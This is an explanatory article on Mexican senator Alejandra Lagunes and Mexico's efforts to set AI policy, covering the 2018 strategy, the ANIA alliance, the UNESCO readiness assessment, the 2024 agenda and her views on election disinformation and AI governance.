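# Alejandra Lagunes and the push for AI legislation in Mexico

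## Who is Alejandra Lagunes, and what had Mexico done about AI before 2023?

Alejandra Lagunes Soto Ruíz is a Mexican communications specialist and politician. She ran the federal government's digital policy for most of Enrique Peña Nieto's presidency (2012–2018), then served in the Senate for the Green Party (PVEM) until August 2024. In 2023 she promoted the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA), an alliance of legislators, officials, companies, academics and civil society that sought a national policy on artificial intelligence. Mexico had produced one earlier AI strategy, in 2018. Her former office helped produce it shortly after she left, and the next government dropped it.

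### From the digital strategy office to the Senate

Before entering government, Lagunes worked for more than ten years at technology companies including Yahoo, MSN, Google and Televisa Interactive Media, according to CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America. She also coordinated the digital side of election campaigns, including Peña Nieto's run for president. During the 2012 handover of power, she coordinated the e-government programme. That programme led to the creation of the Coordinación de Estrategia Digital Nacional (the digital strategy office) in the President's office, which she went on to head.

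The office's main product was the National Digital Strategy, which Peña Nieto and Lagunes launched in November 2013. Its five objectives, which did not include AI, were a more digital government, the digital economy, education, health and public safety. The most visible result was gob.mx, a single website for government information and services. *Estado digital, el momento de las grandes decisiones* (Martinez, 2018) put the strategy at 94% complete across 69 lines of action, but this was the office's own score, since Yolanda Martinez was running it by then. Lagunes was also government co-chair of the Open Government Partnership, an international body in which governments and civic groups agree on transparency measures (Open Government Partnership, *Alejandra Lagunes*).

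Her public remarks on technology in these years were mostly about growth. At the 2017 convention of CANIETI, the Mexican electronics, telecommunications and software industry chamber, she talked about mastering new technologies, expanding education and laying the regulatory groundwork for Mexico's potential, according to a short summary by Nearshore Americas. The summary describes regulation as something industry needs in order to develop, and does not mention AI or harm from technology.

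She left the office at the end of 2017. An unsigned political column in El Universal, written in late December, reported that she had left to join the campaign team of José Antonio Meade, the presidential candidate of a coalition that included the PVEM. The column relied on unnamed sources, but it fits GovInsider's *Yolanda Martinez, National Digital Strategy Coordinator, MexicoDigital, Mexico* (2018), in which Martinez describes herself as the office's coordinator until 30 November 2018, the last day of Peña Nieto's term.

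Meade lost the July 2018 election. Lagunes entered the Senate in the legislature that opened that September and stayed until the next one closed on 31 August 2024, the date given in *LXV Legislature of the Mexican Congress*.

### The 2018 report

Work on AI began while Lagunes still headed the office. Zapata and Gomez-Mont (2020), in *Mexico*, date the decision to develop a strategy to 2017 and attribute it to the government and partners from business, universities, civil society and international cooperation. CAF, the Latin American development bank that published their paper, introduces both as leaders of the initiative they describe, Enrique Zapata from government and Constanza Gomez-Mont from civil society, as head of C Minds, a Mexican organisation that works on technology policy. They credit the Office of the President and do not mention Lagunes. There is little basis for crediting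 her with more than being in charge when the work started.

The first step was a study, *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution*, which C Minds wrote with Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments. The OECD lists E. Martinho-Truswell as first author. Malta Business Weekly names the British Embassy in Mexico as the client, while Zapata and Gomez-Mont say that the Mexican and British governments commissioned it jointly through Britain's Prosperity Fund. The two accounts are compatible if the embassy acted for Britain.

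The consultants assessed Mexico's strengths and weaknesses and gathered the views of more than 80 Mexican experts. They sorted their recommendations into five areas, which DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary from George Washington University, sets out in some detail:

- **Government and public services:** create a steering group for AI and design an Office for AI to carry the strategy across ministries.
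- **Research and development:** found a national AI research centre, reform intellectual property law, and build a "data sandbox" in which researchers and companies could share data.
- **Skills and education:** train and certify civil servants, teach computational thinking in schools, and add master's and doctoral places in AI and data science.
- **Data infrastructure:** maintain open public data, build datasets that represent Mexico's population, and update privacy law.
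- **Ethics and regulation:** set up a Mexican AI ethics council to issue guidelines and quality marks, and revise competition law to take account of the value of data.

Most of this was meant to build capacity. The legal proposals were to amend existing laws on privacy, competition and intellectual property and to set up an ethics council that would use guidelines and quality marks, rather than to pass a single law on AI.

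The study's most repeated figure is the consultants' estimate that 19% of Mexican jobs, or 9.8 million, could be exposed to automation within 15 years. The Aspen Institute (2025) adds that men held most of them. A job counts as exposed if machines might take over the work, whether or not an employer ever makes the change, so an exposed job may never be lost. The estimate also predates the chatbots and software agents that have since exposed office work to automation, so it is a poor guide to which jobs are at risk now.

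### The strategy of March 2018

The Office of the President launched the Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial MX 2018 (the 2018 strategy) in March 2018 with partners from civil society and universities. Malta Business Weekly reports that the consultants' study was published in June, so the officials presumably worked from its findings before publication.

Lagunes had been gone for about three months, and Martinez and her team appear to have presented the work. In the GovInsider interview, Martinez lists the country report among the things "we presented" in 2018, and Malta Business Weekly quotes her introducing Mexico's plans for AI.

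The strategy itself was short. Zapata and Gomez-Mont list five actions:

1. Set up a subcommission on AI, led by the Office of the President, with seats for industry, civil society, universities and some local governments.
2. Document how industry and government were using AI and what they needed.
3. Put the consultants' medium- and long-term recommendations out to public consultation.
4. Represent Mexico on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20.
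5. Work with all interested groups towards an official national policy that could survive a change of government.

It is debatable whether this amounts to a national strategy. Zapata and Gomez-Mont call it the first in Latin America and one of the first ten in the world, and others have repeated the claim. UNESCO's *Evaluación del estadío de preparación de la inteligencia artificial* (2024), which draws on their account, more cautiously describes an initiative that set out to prepare a strategy and produced a list of policy recommendations. The fifth action supports UNESCO's wording, because it left the official policy for later.

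Some of the actions produced results. Mexican diplomats put forward United Nations resolution 73/17, which urged countries to keep examining the effects of rapid technological change, including AI. In November 2018, its last month, the government published a set of principles and an impact-analysis guide for AI systems in the federal administration. The OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* lists among the aims explaining automated decisions to the people who deal with such systems, reducing discriminatory bias in the data, and letting individuals dispute a decision. The OECD classes the guide as self-regulation.

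### How the strategy lapsed

Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office as president on 1 December 2018. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that much of the government's digital work then stopped as priorities shifted. They had led that work, so they have an interest in the matter, but other sources agree with them. According to a document from the IFT, then the telecommunications regulator, none of the actions that the digital strategy office announced in 2018 for planning its new programme covered the design of AI policy. The new National Digital Strategy, published in September 2021, dealt with austerity, better use of government computer equipment and internet coverage. UNESCO found no mention of AI in it.

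Federal spending on digital equipment also fell, from 0.69% of programmable expenditure in 2018 to 0.56% in 2023, according to an estimate by the consultancy Social Intelligence Unit cited by UNESCO. Mexico still joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum of governments and experts that began in June 2020, and in November 2021 it approved UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Neither step gave Mexico a new domestic plan to replace the abandoned strategy, which Lagunes returned to in a Senate resolution in 2023.

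The 2018 strategy was easy to drop because it was an executive initiative with no statute behind it. It relied on a coalition of supporters to keep it going when the government changed.

That coalition, IA2030Mx, did outlast the government. It began in 2018 with nine or ten institutions (accounts differ) and grew to more than 110. In late 2019 it set up six working groups, chaired by C Minds, to draft a national agenda from the bottom up. It published the Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial in 2020. According to UNESCO, more than 400 people contributed. The agenda's six themes were data, infrastructure and cybersecurity; ethics; research; government and public services; skills; and Mexicans living abroad. They overlap heavily with the consultants' five areas. Because the agenda was a civil society document, it did not bind any ministry.

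Several official documents confuse this agenda with ANIA's later work. The OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda* entry describes the IA2030Mx agenda but names ANIA as the body responsible for implementing it. Slides from Secihti, the federal science ministry, call the 2020 agenda "ANIA". The alliance did not exist until April 2023, and its own proposal, for 2024–2030, is a separate text.

### Mexico's place in the readiness index

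Advocates of a new AI policy often point to Mexico's fall in the Government AI Readiness Index, which Oxford Insights compiles. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, gives the usual figures, a drop from 22nd place in 2018 to 68th in 2023. Secihti's slides present this as a loss of 46 positions.

Subtracting one of Mexico's ranks from the other is misleading. UNESCO dates the first ranking to 2017 and points out that it covered only the 35 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, while the 2023 edition covered 193 countries. Mexico could have dropped dozens of places just because Oxford Insights added countries that would have outranked it from the start.

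UNESCO's fairer comparison also shows Mexico falling behind. Thirteen OECD countries, including Chile, Estonia, Poland and Turkey, ranked below Mexico in 2017, and all of them had passed it by 2023. Unless one of the 21 countries ahead of Mexico in 2017 also dropped below it, Mexico fell from the middle of the original group to the bottom.

In 2023, Mexico scored 50.37 out of 100 overall, compared with 63.7 for Brazil, 61.95 for Chile and 57.85 for Colombia. It did fairly well on data and infrastructure (68.49) but badly on government (43.08) and the technology sector (39.55). The government score depends partly on whether a country has a strategic vision for AI and suitable regulation, so Mexico lost points for having no strategy. The lack of a strategy cannot explain the even lower technology score.

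Oxford Insights has since rebuilt the index. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) use 69 indicators to assess how far governments in 195 countries can harness AI to benefit the public. Earlier editions assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services, so ranks under the new method can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

### How a proposal becomes law in Mexico

A law is much harder to pass than an executive strategy, but it stays in force until Congress repeals it, while a strategy can lapse when the president who issued it leaves office.

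The president, any federal deputy or senator, a state legislature, or a group of citizens equal to 0.13% of the electoral roll may present a bill (*iniciativa*). Presenting a bill is easy and doesn't commit anyone else to supporting it. The chamber that receives it sends it to one or more committees, which must normally approve a report (*dictamen*) before the full chamber can vote. The report may accept, change or reject the bill. Many bills never get a report and go no further.

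If the first chamber passes the bill, it goes to the second, which follows the same steps. If the second chamber changes the text, it goes back to the first. Once both agree, the president either publishes the law in the official gazette or returns it with objections, which Congress can override by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Amending the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the members present in each chamber, then approval by at least 17 of the 32 state legislatures, counting Mexico City's. In the legislature that ended in 2024, two-thirds meant 86 senators and 334 deputies if all 128 senators and 500 deputies were present. A small party like the PVEM could not come close to those numbers without the largest blocs.

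Article 73 of Mexico's Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Congress may legislate, and powers that the Constitution does not give to the federation belong to the states. In 2023 the list did not mention AI, but Congress could still regulate it within fields it already controlled, such as telecommunications, commerce or data protection. A "general law", which divides duties among federal, state and municipal authorities, needs a firmer constitutional basis, so a legislator who wants one for AI may first have to get Article 73 amended.

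Senators can also propose a non-binding resolution (*punto de acuerdo*), by which a chamber asks another authority to act or to report. It needs no vote in the other chamber. In October 2019, early in her time as a senator, Lagunes (2019) used one, *Proposición con punto de acuerdo*, to call on the digital strategy office, which she had once led, and the ministry that oversees the civil service to report on how far they had carried out the government's decree and guide on open data.

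## What is ANIA, and what did it propose?

Lagunes launched ANIA in the Senate on 20 April 2023, though UNESCO dates the presentation to 21 April. That August she described it as a way to strengthen Mexico's AI sector and talk openly about the technology's effects, according to the news site Vocero. Its stated aim was for AI to benefit humanity and support Mexico's sustainable development.

Lagunes coordinated the alliance, according to *Inteligencia artificial responsable*, an article by Tec de Monterrey, one of the participating universities. ANIA had four lines of work: expert round tables, webinars and workshops, a collection of real uses of AI, and international cooperation meant to lead to a regional bloc. It held its first national meeting in October 2023. The second included representatives from Cisco, HP, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Meta, the national university (UNAM) and the association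 of Mexican universities.

Public descriptions call ANIA a mechanism, a collaborative effort or a platform, but give no legal form or budget. Its supporters were still asking in 2025 for it to become a permanent advisory body, so it evidently had not been one before then. The documented outside help was for particular projects. For example, UNESCO gave technical support for the readiness assessment, and Microsoft was a partner in a later case study.

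The executive branch had little visible involvement at the start. Vocero's list of guests at a Senate event on 2 August 2023, where ANIA announced its work with UNESCO, includes nobody from a federal ministry or the digital strategy office. It does include senators from several parties, the chair of the lower house's science committee, and the heads of two independent agencies: INAI, which oversaw data protection and access to public information, and the IFT, the telecommunications regulator.

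### How the readiness assessment worked

UNESCO designed its readiness assessment to help member states carry out the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It assesses a country's laws, institutions and capacities, not AI systems themselves. The Mexican version has five parts: law and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure.

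ANIA asked UNESCO for help in June 2023. Centro-i, a Mexican research organisation, ran the method, with its director, Elena Estavillo, as lead expert. The request came from an alliance based in the Senate, so no ministry had an obvious duty to act on the results.

The organisers then put out an open call for experts and held 18 round tables, grouped under six themes:

- public policy and rights
- education and labour markets
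- cybersecurity and risk management
- gender, inclusion and social responsibility
- infrastructure and data
- innovation and industry

More than 250 people and organisations contributed, including legislators, federal and state officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. An open call attracts people who already care about the subject, so the contributions can't be taken to represent Mexican public opinion.

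Some of what the tables produced appears in the final text. Vocero reported that when Lagunes presented the conclusions of the six themes, she called for AI to be included in the National Development Plan, which sets each government's priorities. UNESCO (2024) made the same recommendation when it released the assessment. An INAI official had told the meeting that Mexico needed to reform its law on personal data held by companies, and UNESCO likewise advised starting from existing laws and changing them where necessary.

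Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, presented the report in the Senate on 3 July 2024 with Lagunes and Estavillo. ANIA had published its agenda seven weeks earlier. UNESCO says its method also guided the agenda, so ANIA must have worked from the round tables and unpublished findings.

### What the assessment found

The most quoted figures are about planning. Mexico scored 2.78 out of 100 for vision and institutions, against a Latin American average of 33.68, and 8.33 for strategy, against an average of 35.41. UNESCO took both scores from the 2023 Latin American AI Index. A group of institutions launched the index that August at the headquarters of ECLAC (CEPAL in Spanish), according to ECLAC's *Artificial Intelligence Can Contribute to Transforming Development Models* (2023). UNESCO belonged to that group, so the scores are not independent support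 for its diagnosis.

Both scores also cover less than they seem to. UNESCO attributes them mainly to Mexico having no current AI strategy and no way for the public to take part in making one. A government could presumably raise both a good deal by publishing a strategy after a public consultation, even if it then did little to carry it out.

The findings also included problems that would take longer to fix. The federal budget had no line for AI, and it was unclear which authority was responsible for what. Twenty of the 32 states had no digital policy in 2022. Mexico had no cybersecurity law or national strategy on cybersecurity. The Senate had not ratified the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, although Mexico had spoken in favour of it in 2014. In 2021, only 29% of primary schools had internet access for teaching. The country's 68 indigenous languages have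 very little presence online, which makes it hard to build training data that represent their speakers.

Mexico had some strengths in AI research despite lacking a plan. It had the most graduates in Latin America from master's courses in computing and related subjects in 2022, and Mexico and Brazil together accounted for 95% of the region's AI patents, according to UNESCO. But Mexico's scientific output on AI was still low by international standards. Venture capital investment in AI slowed from $266 million in 2022 to $150 million in the first nine months of 2023.

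The legal findings were the most encouraging. Mexico already had rules on discrimination, personal data and due process that could apply to AI, and it ranked second of 138 countries for the strength of its access-to-information law. UNESCO warned that these rules had little practical effect on AI without a plan to apply them, and that poorer people often could not get to court. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm, for example, might have a legal right but be unable to afford to enforce it.

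UNESCO grouped its advice into four main recommendations:

1. Map the AI ecosystem, meaning who develops, uses and is affected by AI in Mexico.
2. Build a legal framework, starting from the rules that already apply and then adapting them or writing new ones.
3. Design the institutions that will govern AI, with a say for different levels of government, universities, industry and civil society.
4. Issue a national AI strategy covering cybersecurity, ethics and inclusion, education and jobs, and infrastructure.

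The Senate could carry out only part of ANIA's programme. Legislators can write laws and create agencies, but the executive has to draft the strategy, pay for it and run it.

The diagnosis reached the next federal administration. Slides from a 2025 forum, posted on Secihti's website, repeat UNESCO's finding that Mexico has no national AI strategy, along with the country's very low score for institutions. The slides show that the assessment was in use outside the Senate, but not that the ministry had adopted the proposed remedy.

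### Lagunes's work with UNESCO and Latin America

Lagunes's work with UNESCO centred on the assessment. She announced it at an online forum on AI ethics, opened the August 2023 event at which Ramos spoke, and presented the result in 2024. UNESCO thanks her and the ANIA team by name in the report. It separately thanks the Mexican government for taking part in its forums in Chile in 2023 and Slovenia in 2024, so the government dealt with UNESCO on AI directly while ANIA worked from the Senate.

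Her regional ambitions are harder to link to results. ANIA wanted to help create a regional bloc, but this remained an aim. The clearest regional product is a CAF case study that presents ANIA as an example to other countries. According to the OECD's page *Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, ANIA also began an analysis with the British Embassy and Mexico's development cooperation agency to encourage technical exchange and update information on the state of AI in Mexico.

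### The 2024 agenda

ANIA presented its *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030* (the 2024 agenda) in the Senate on 15 May 2024, according to Galicia Abogados' *National Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Mexico 2024-2030* (2024). The presidential election was less than three weeks away, and the years in the title match the next president's term. Lagunes had three and a half months left as a senator. The agenda's recommendations were therefore for people who had not yet taken office, and they were not legally binding.

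ANIA's report contains eight public policy recommendations with 56 actions to carry them out, 29 recommendations on regulation, 14 on governance and three on indicators, according to Mexico Business News' *Senate Receives ANIA Report on AI Governance, Proposals* (2025). Three recommendations on indicators is few for a six-year plan of this size, since indicators are how anyone would later check whether a government had carried out the rest.

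Risk-based rules are among the most concrete proposals. Under these rules, the duties on a developer or user grow with the harm a system could do. A spam filter might face no special duties, while a system that helps decide who gets a loan could need testing, written records and human supervision. The European Union built its AI Act on this principle. This approach avoids a lot of paperwork for low-risk uses, but someone has to decide how to categorize each use and revise the list as the technology changes.

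Regulatory sandboxes are meant to help with that. In one, a company tries out a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed, and the regulator learns what permanent rules might need to cover. This is different from the "data sandbox" of 2018. ANIA's working groups saw regulatory sandboxes as a flexible way to deal with technical, legal and ethical problems together. But a company could get lighter rules while the public gets little in return, so the value of a sandbox depends on who may enter, what they must disclose and who pays if a test harms someone.

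The agenda also covers neurorights, proposed rights that protect mental privacy, identity and free will against technology that reads or alters brain activity. ANIA had a technical subgroup on neurorights, and Lagunes (2024) put forward a bill on them two months after the presentation. Neurorights overlap with AI because devices that record brain signals need software to interpret them, but they also apply to devices that stimulate the brain, which a law limited to AI might not cover.

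ANIA proposed two new bodies, a digital agency and an ethics committee. The committee resembles the AI ethics council in the 2018 study, and its influence would depend on whether ministries had to follow its advice or at least explain why they had not. The government that took office in October 2024 created an Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications. The OECD's page *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030* describes the agency's main purpose as putting in-person government procedures online. Its other aims include pooling the government's technical capacity and cutting costs. The agency resembles Lagunes's old digital strategy office more than an AI authority, and its creation is weak evidence that the new government was following ANIA's advice. According to the same OECD page, nobody has evaluated the agenda.

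Mexico Business News' *INAI Launches Agenda to Position Mexico as AI Governance Leader* (2024) wrongly credits the document to INAI, whose president, Blanca Ibarra, and commissioner Josefina Román spoke at the presentation. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes the document as a joint effort by experts from many sectors, which ANIA coordinated in collaboration with UNESCO. UNESCO also credits ANIA, as did Mexico Business News a year later. INAI was a prominent supporter, but ANIA was responsible for the text. Galicia Abogados, a business law firm, says its technology counsel, Xavier Careaga, helped write it.

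### A different set of priorities

On 10 August 2024, nine Mexican specialists published another proposal for the incoming government, *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* (Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues, 2024). They wrote as individuals, but they came from two groups: experts whom Mexico had nominated to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, and Mexican members of a feminist AI research network. They addressed the paper first to those in power, especially the next president.

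Like ANIA and UNESCO, they want a national strategy, stronger data protection, public participation and rules based on human rights, and they cite UNESCO's Recommendation as a standard to follow. They go further by saying the strategy must include an action plan that names responsible institutions, budgets, indicators, and ways to hold officials to account and repair harm.

The larger difference is about power. Ricaurte and colleagues argue that many countries of the global South supply the AI industry with natural resources, data, cheap labour and customers but have little say in its global governance. They say Mexico should therefore decide which part of the production chain it wants to occupy and invest in public computing infrastructure. They also want limits on police and military use of AI, and labour protection for digital platform workers. Lagunes had said that the debate should be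 social as well as technological, but ANIA emphasized ethics, innovation and cooperation with industry, and put less weight on who owns the technology.

Their summary and main recommendations do not mention ANIA, but they contain a criticism that could apply to it: earlier initiatives had failed to consider groups such as women, disabled people, indigenous and Afro-descendant people, migrants, children and platform workers. If the criticism was meant to include ANIA, it is too sweeping, because ANIA had a round table on gender and inclusion and its work with UNESCO gave some attention to indigenous languages. But discussing a group is different from including its members in the discussion. The organisations that Tec de Monterrey listed at ANIA's second meeting were large technology companies and universities, which gives the criticism some force.

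### The loss of INAI and the IFT

In its assessment, UNESCO listed Mexico's independent agencies among the country's strengths and praised their resilience. INAI could issue rules on the use of personal data. The IFT could issue standards or recommendations as long as they didn't conflict with existing law, and it had experience with competition policy in telecommunications. UNESCO suggested that Mexico rely on both agencies while it built a system for governing AI.

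INAI was already in trouble when the work began. Nine days after ANIA's launch, Excélsior (2023) reported that President López Obrador was urging allied senators to keep trying to abolish INAI. At the August 2023 forum, Ibarra asked senators to fill the vacancies that had left INAI without a quorum, the minimum number of commissioners it needed to make decisions.

Congress abolished INAI and the IFT through a constitutional reform in December 2024. INAI closed in March 2025, and its data protection work passed to the federal anti-corruption ministry. A new telecommunications commission, attached to the digital agency, replaced the IFT in October 2025. The officials who now do this work belong to the executive branch, which is a large user of personal data and a likely user of AI.

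This makes a central part of the assessment out of date. A legislator who follows UNESCO's advice today has to decide again who would supervise AI systems and whether that body could act against a ministry. The change also affects a smaller recommendation, for a single digital identity system managed by an autonomous body. UNESCO's points about schools, research and cybersecurity don't depend on either agency.

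### Is ANIA a model for other countries?

*ANIA Mexico Use Case* (Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda, 2024), a study developed in partnership with Microsoft and published by CAF, presents the alliance as a model of AI governance that other countries in Latin America and the Caribbean could copy. It cites as achievements the agenda, 14 documented AI projects in important sectors, and AcademIA, a training programme with more than 3,000 participants.

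ANIA delivered the study in April 2025 to the Senate AI commission, a body of the 2024–2027 legislature that studies AI and drafts a law on it. Cristina Martínez Pinto, who heads the consultancy PIT Policy Lab, explained possible ways to improve AI governance. The study also lists problems, which Mexico Business News summarises as low participation by the federal government, technical barriers to adoption and the effects of changes of government. It recommends making ANIA a permanent advisory body so that the work can continue.

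Microsoft's role calls for some caution because the company sells AI products to businesses and public bodies, so it benefits when governments encourage adoption and consult industry about the rules. It has since backed similar work, joining UNESCO and CANIETI in November 2025 to launch a project on how companies govern their own use of AI, as reported in Mexico Business News' *UNESCO, CANIETI, and Microsoft Launch "Modelo México"*. None of this shows that Microsoft changed the study's conclusions. The study's criticisms are more believable than the rest, because neither ANIA nor its sponsor had much to gain from reporting that the federal government had stayed away.

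The description "replicable" is more doubtful. ANIA's achievements are documents, courses and other products, which don't show that public policy changed. Another country could copy the method of bringing many sectors together, asking UNESCO for a diagnosis and publishing an agenda, but it would have the same weakness unless its government took part from the start. IA2030Mx had already written a national agenda, but no government adopted it. ANIA improved on that by working inside the Senate and with a UN agency, but it lost its main sponsor in Congress when Lagunes's term ended.

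### ANIA since 2024

ANIA's practical work was mostly teaching and publicity. AcademIA aimed to improve digital literacy, and reached teachers, women and small and medium-sized businesses in particular. Martínez Pinto and González Zepeda describe the 3,000 participants as trained, while Mexico Business News says only that the programme reached them. Neither account gives completion rates or test results. The study, which CAF dates to 2024, and the news report of April 2025 give the same total, so we can't tell from them whether the courses grew in between.

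In 2024 ANIA also helped run awards for public-sector AI projects, with the IFT, the Latin American Internet Association and u-GOB, an organisation that promotes digital government. The winners recorded by the IFT include Axobot, from the finance ministry of the state of Michoacán, and a project by a public high school system to improve students' results. The federal government still had no plan for AI at the time.

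ANIA last made a well-documented intervention in national policy in April 2025, when it delivered the case study. It does not appear to have gained the permanent advisory role. *CCE y Congreso crean Alianza Nacional Digital* (Simón, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Congress and the CCE, Mexico's main business council, launched a separate Alianza Nacional Digital to improve rules on AI and cybersecurity. The new alliance is meant to share knowledge and foreign experience to help design policy, a purpose that overlaps heavily with ANIA's. Congress would have had less need of it if ANIA had become the standing forum its supporters wanted.

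Later that month, as Congress worked towards a general AI law by the end of the year, specialists warned that Mexico still had no national vision for its role in AI, according to ABC Color's *México avanza hacia una ley de IA* (2026). UNESCO and ANIA had made the same complaint in 2024.

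## What does Lagunes say about the risks and governance of AI?

In her public statements on AI, most of them from 2023 and 2024, Lagunes says the technology could do Mexico a lot of good if the country builds ethics into it early. She mostly names harms that AI can already cause, such as distorted images of candidates and biased government decisions, and has said little about advanced AI.

News reports of Senate events briefly paraphrased much of what Lagunes said in 2023, so her exact words are often unknown. A January 2024 interview and the transcript of an August 2024 speech are better guides to her thinking.

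### The harms she names

Lagunes gave her fullest list of AI risks at the fourth of ANIA's round tables, on gender, inclusion and social responsibility. Vocero reported on 28 November 2023 that she called the environment, work and election campaigns high-risk areas that needed urgent attention. She also expected the government to start using AI to speed up its work, and wanted rules on the quality of the data used, because of bias in databases and in how developers build the systems.

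Data quality matters because a model learns from past records. If an agency's files leave out people who never managed to apply for a benefit, a model trained on those files may classify such people as not needing it, and the agency could then repeat the mistake nationwide. A rule on data could catch this before the system makes any decisions, but only if somebody inspects the ministries' databases. INAI was the obvious candidate for that job in 2023, but it no longer exists.

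Lagunes said that data centres running AI would produce 1% of emissions within two or three years, and that regulation should cover this. Vocero's report gives no source for the forecast and doesn't specify whether she meant Mexican or world emissions, so the figure is hard to check.

She named work as a high-risk area, but other speakers gave the details. At the sixth round table, Estavillo, the lead expert on the readiness assessment, said that Mexico had no education or employment strategy to prepare people for AI. Vocero quoted her as saying that only 1% of the population reported AI skills or activities in 2022.

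Lagunes was more hopeful about jobs. In Context's *Latin America joins global AI regulations race as threats grow*, an interview that Stabroek News (2024) reprinted on 24 January, she said AI could create work for Mexican software engineers, who would build tools for local needs such as healthcare and public safety. She also saw an opportunity in making microchips. She wanted children to learn coding, English and maths, and older people to learn digital skills. These proposals aim to produce more skilled workers, but offer little to people whose jobs are taken over by machines.

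Lagunes describes privacy mainly as a right that a future law should protect. Vocero reported that when she presented the conclusions of the six round tables, she said protecting privacy, dignity and personal data would help people trust digital services.

### Inclusion and benefits

Lagunes said at the fourth round table that very few women develop AI or program its algorithms. In her conclusions from the whole series, she called for more women in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, training for teachers, and public policies to preserve indigenous languages and cultures as AI spreads. Two other speakers at the fourth round table made related demands, though Lagunes did not adopt them as her own in the press reports. Claudia May del Pozo, who directs the Eon Institute, a Mexican AI policy organisation, asked senators for laws to bring more women into technical fields. Adriana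 Labardini, president of the group Conectadas, wanted equal numbers of men and women in the governance of business chambers, where she said women held 6% of positions.

At an online forum in mid-2023, Lagunes said AI could help close inequality gaps and solve problems in health, education, food and climate change, according to Vocero. She repeated nearly the same list at a webinar that July. She listed climate among both the benefits and the harms of AI, but did not try to work out which effect would be larger.

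In the Context interview, she said AI could be "the world's greatest equaliser". That depends on people being able to use it, and UNESCO's assessment found that most Mexican primary schools lacked internet access for teaching. At a forum in the lower house in October 2023, Lagunes said Mexico would have to guarantee universal connectivity, digital and financial inclusion, education, digital trust and the rule of law before regulating AI, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Boletín No. 5253* (2023).

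### What she wanted for the 2024 election

Lagunes discussed harm to elections in more detail than any other risk of AI. In November 2023 she warned that AI could distort the public's picture of candidates. A fake video could show a candidate taking a bribe, for example, or make a weak candidate look impressive. In January 2024 she told Context that she feared AI-generated disinformation could sway the 97 million Mexicans eligible to vote that June. She said the greatest challenge was that people could not tell what was real, which would lead them to vote on the basis of "distorted decisions".

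In January 2024 she proposed media literacy as the remedy. The media, electoral authorities and social media platforms would work together to keep citizens informed, and fact-checking organisations would help people spot fakes. She does not appear to have asked for a specific rule on AI in that campaign. She also said that Mexican parties had so far used AI in a positive way. Xóchitl Gálvez, the opposition's presidential candidate, had launched an AI spokesperson called iXóchitl to appeal to younger voters.

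The Senate's closest thing to an institutional response came from its digital rights committee. Lagunes spoke at the committee's launch on 10 November 2023 and called it one of the most important for the country because AI was opening a new era, Vocero reported. Later that month, Mexico Business News reported that the committee was proposing a working group to examine how AI was used during the 2024 election. Such a group could warn people about a problem but would have no power to order a platform to take down a video.

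By then it was probably too late for stronger measures. Article 105 of the Constitution requires Congress to publish electoral laws at least 90 days before the electoral process they apply to, and forbids fundamental changes once it has begun. The 2024 process had begun in September 2023. Media literacy was therefore a realistic choice for that election, though it left most of the checking to voters, who had the least time and information to do it.

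Congress seems not to have adopted any AI rules for the 2024 election. On 22 April, six weeks before election day, the journalist Deyanira Morán told a forum at Mexico City's electoral institute that Mexico had no clear legislation on the use of AI, according to CCO Noticias' *Inteligencia Artificial en elecciones* (2024). At the same forum, Luis Ángel Hurtado, a political communication consultant, preferred educating citizens to regulating AI, which is close to Lagunes's position. Julián Atilano Morales, a researcher at UNAM, wanted rules on very specific uses of AI because those uses were already affecting elections. His UNAM colleague Rocío Aldeco Pérez suggested labelling AI content when it is made.

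Her fear had some basis. 24 Horas (2026) reported that the Eon Institute had detected 44 cases of people using AI to discredit others in the 2024 elections. The count doesn't show how many voters saw or believed the material. Rules on AI in campaigns were still only planned when 24 Horas published the figure in February 2026. A later Senate proposal would ban the use of AI for electoral manipulation, according to El Cronista's *Adiós inteligencia artificial*.

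### How she would govern AI

Lagunes's most consistent position is that ethics should run through everything the state does about AI, including strategies, public policies and bills. She said so at the online forum in mid-2023. By the end of the round tables she had turned this into three pillars for a law:

- **Ethics:** responsible development and use, sound data, algorithms that people can examine, no discrimination, and human supervision.
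- **Human rights:** equality and access, privacy, education, indigenous languages, neurorights and sustainability.
- **Innovation:** a budget, priority at the highest level of government, and a state policy for using AI in public services.

These pillars set out priorities for a law, but they don't specify what a company would have to do, which authority would check, or what would happen if the company broke the rules. "Human supervision", for instance, could mean that an official approves each decision, or only that somebody reviews a sample of decisions afterwards.

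She also wanted what she called a Mexican regulatory model, which government, civil society and academia would build together while learning from other countries. But at the same round table in December 2023, José Eduardo Mendoza Contreras, a commissioner at COFECE, then the competition authority, said that countries cannot set AI rules independently of each other and that Mexico should look to international convergence. If each country had different rules, a company selling one system in many countries would have to meet them all, and might leave out a smaller market.

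The two positions may not differ much in practice. In her speech of 15 August 2024, which the IFT's *Memorias del Concurso Premios IA en Gobierno 2024* (2024) reproduces, Lagunes praised the European Union for being the first group of countries to dare to regulate. She said its rules had many good things in them and expected them to set the pace worldwide. ANIA's 2024 agenda had already proposed risk-based rules like Europe's. Lagunes still hoped Latin America would have a distinct voice, and told Context that it would become the fourth bloc working on AI, after the United States, China and the EU.

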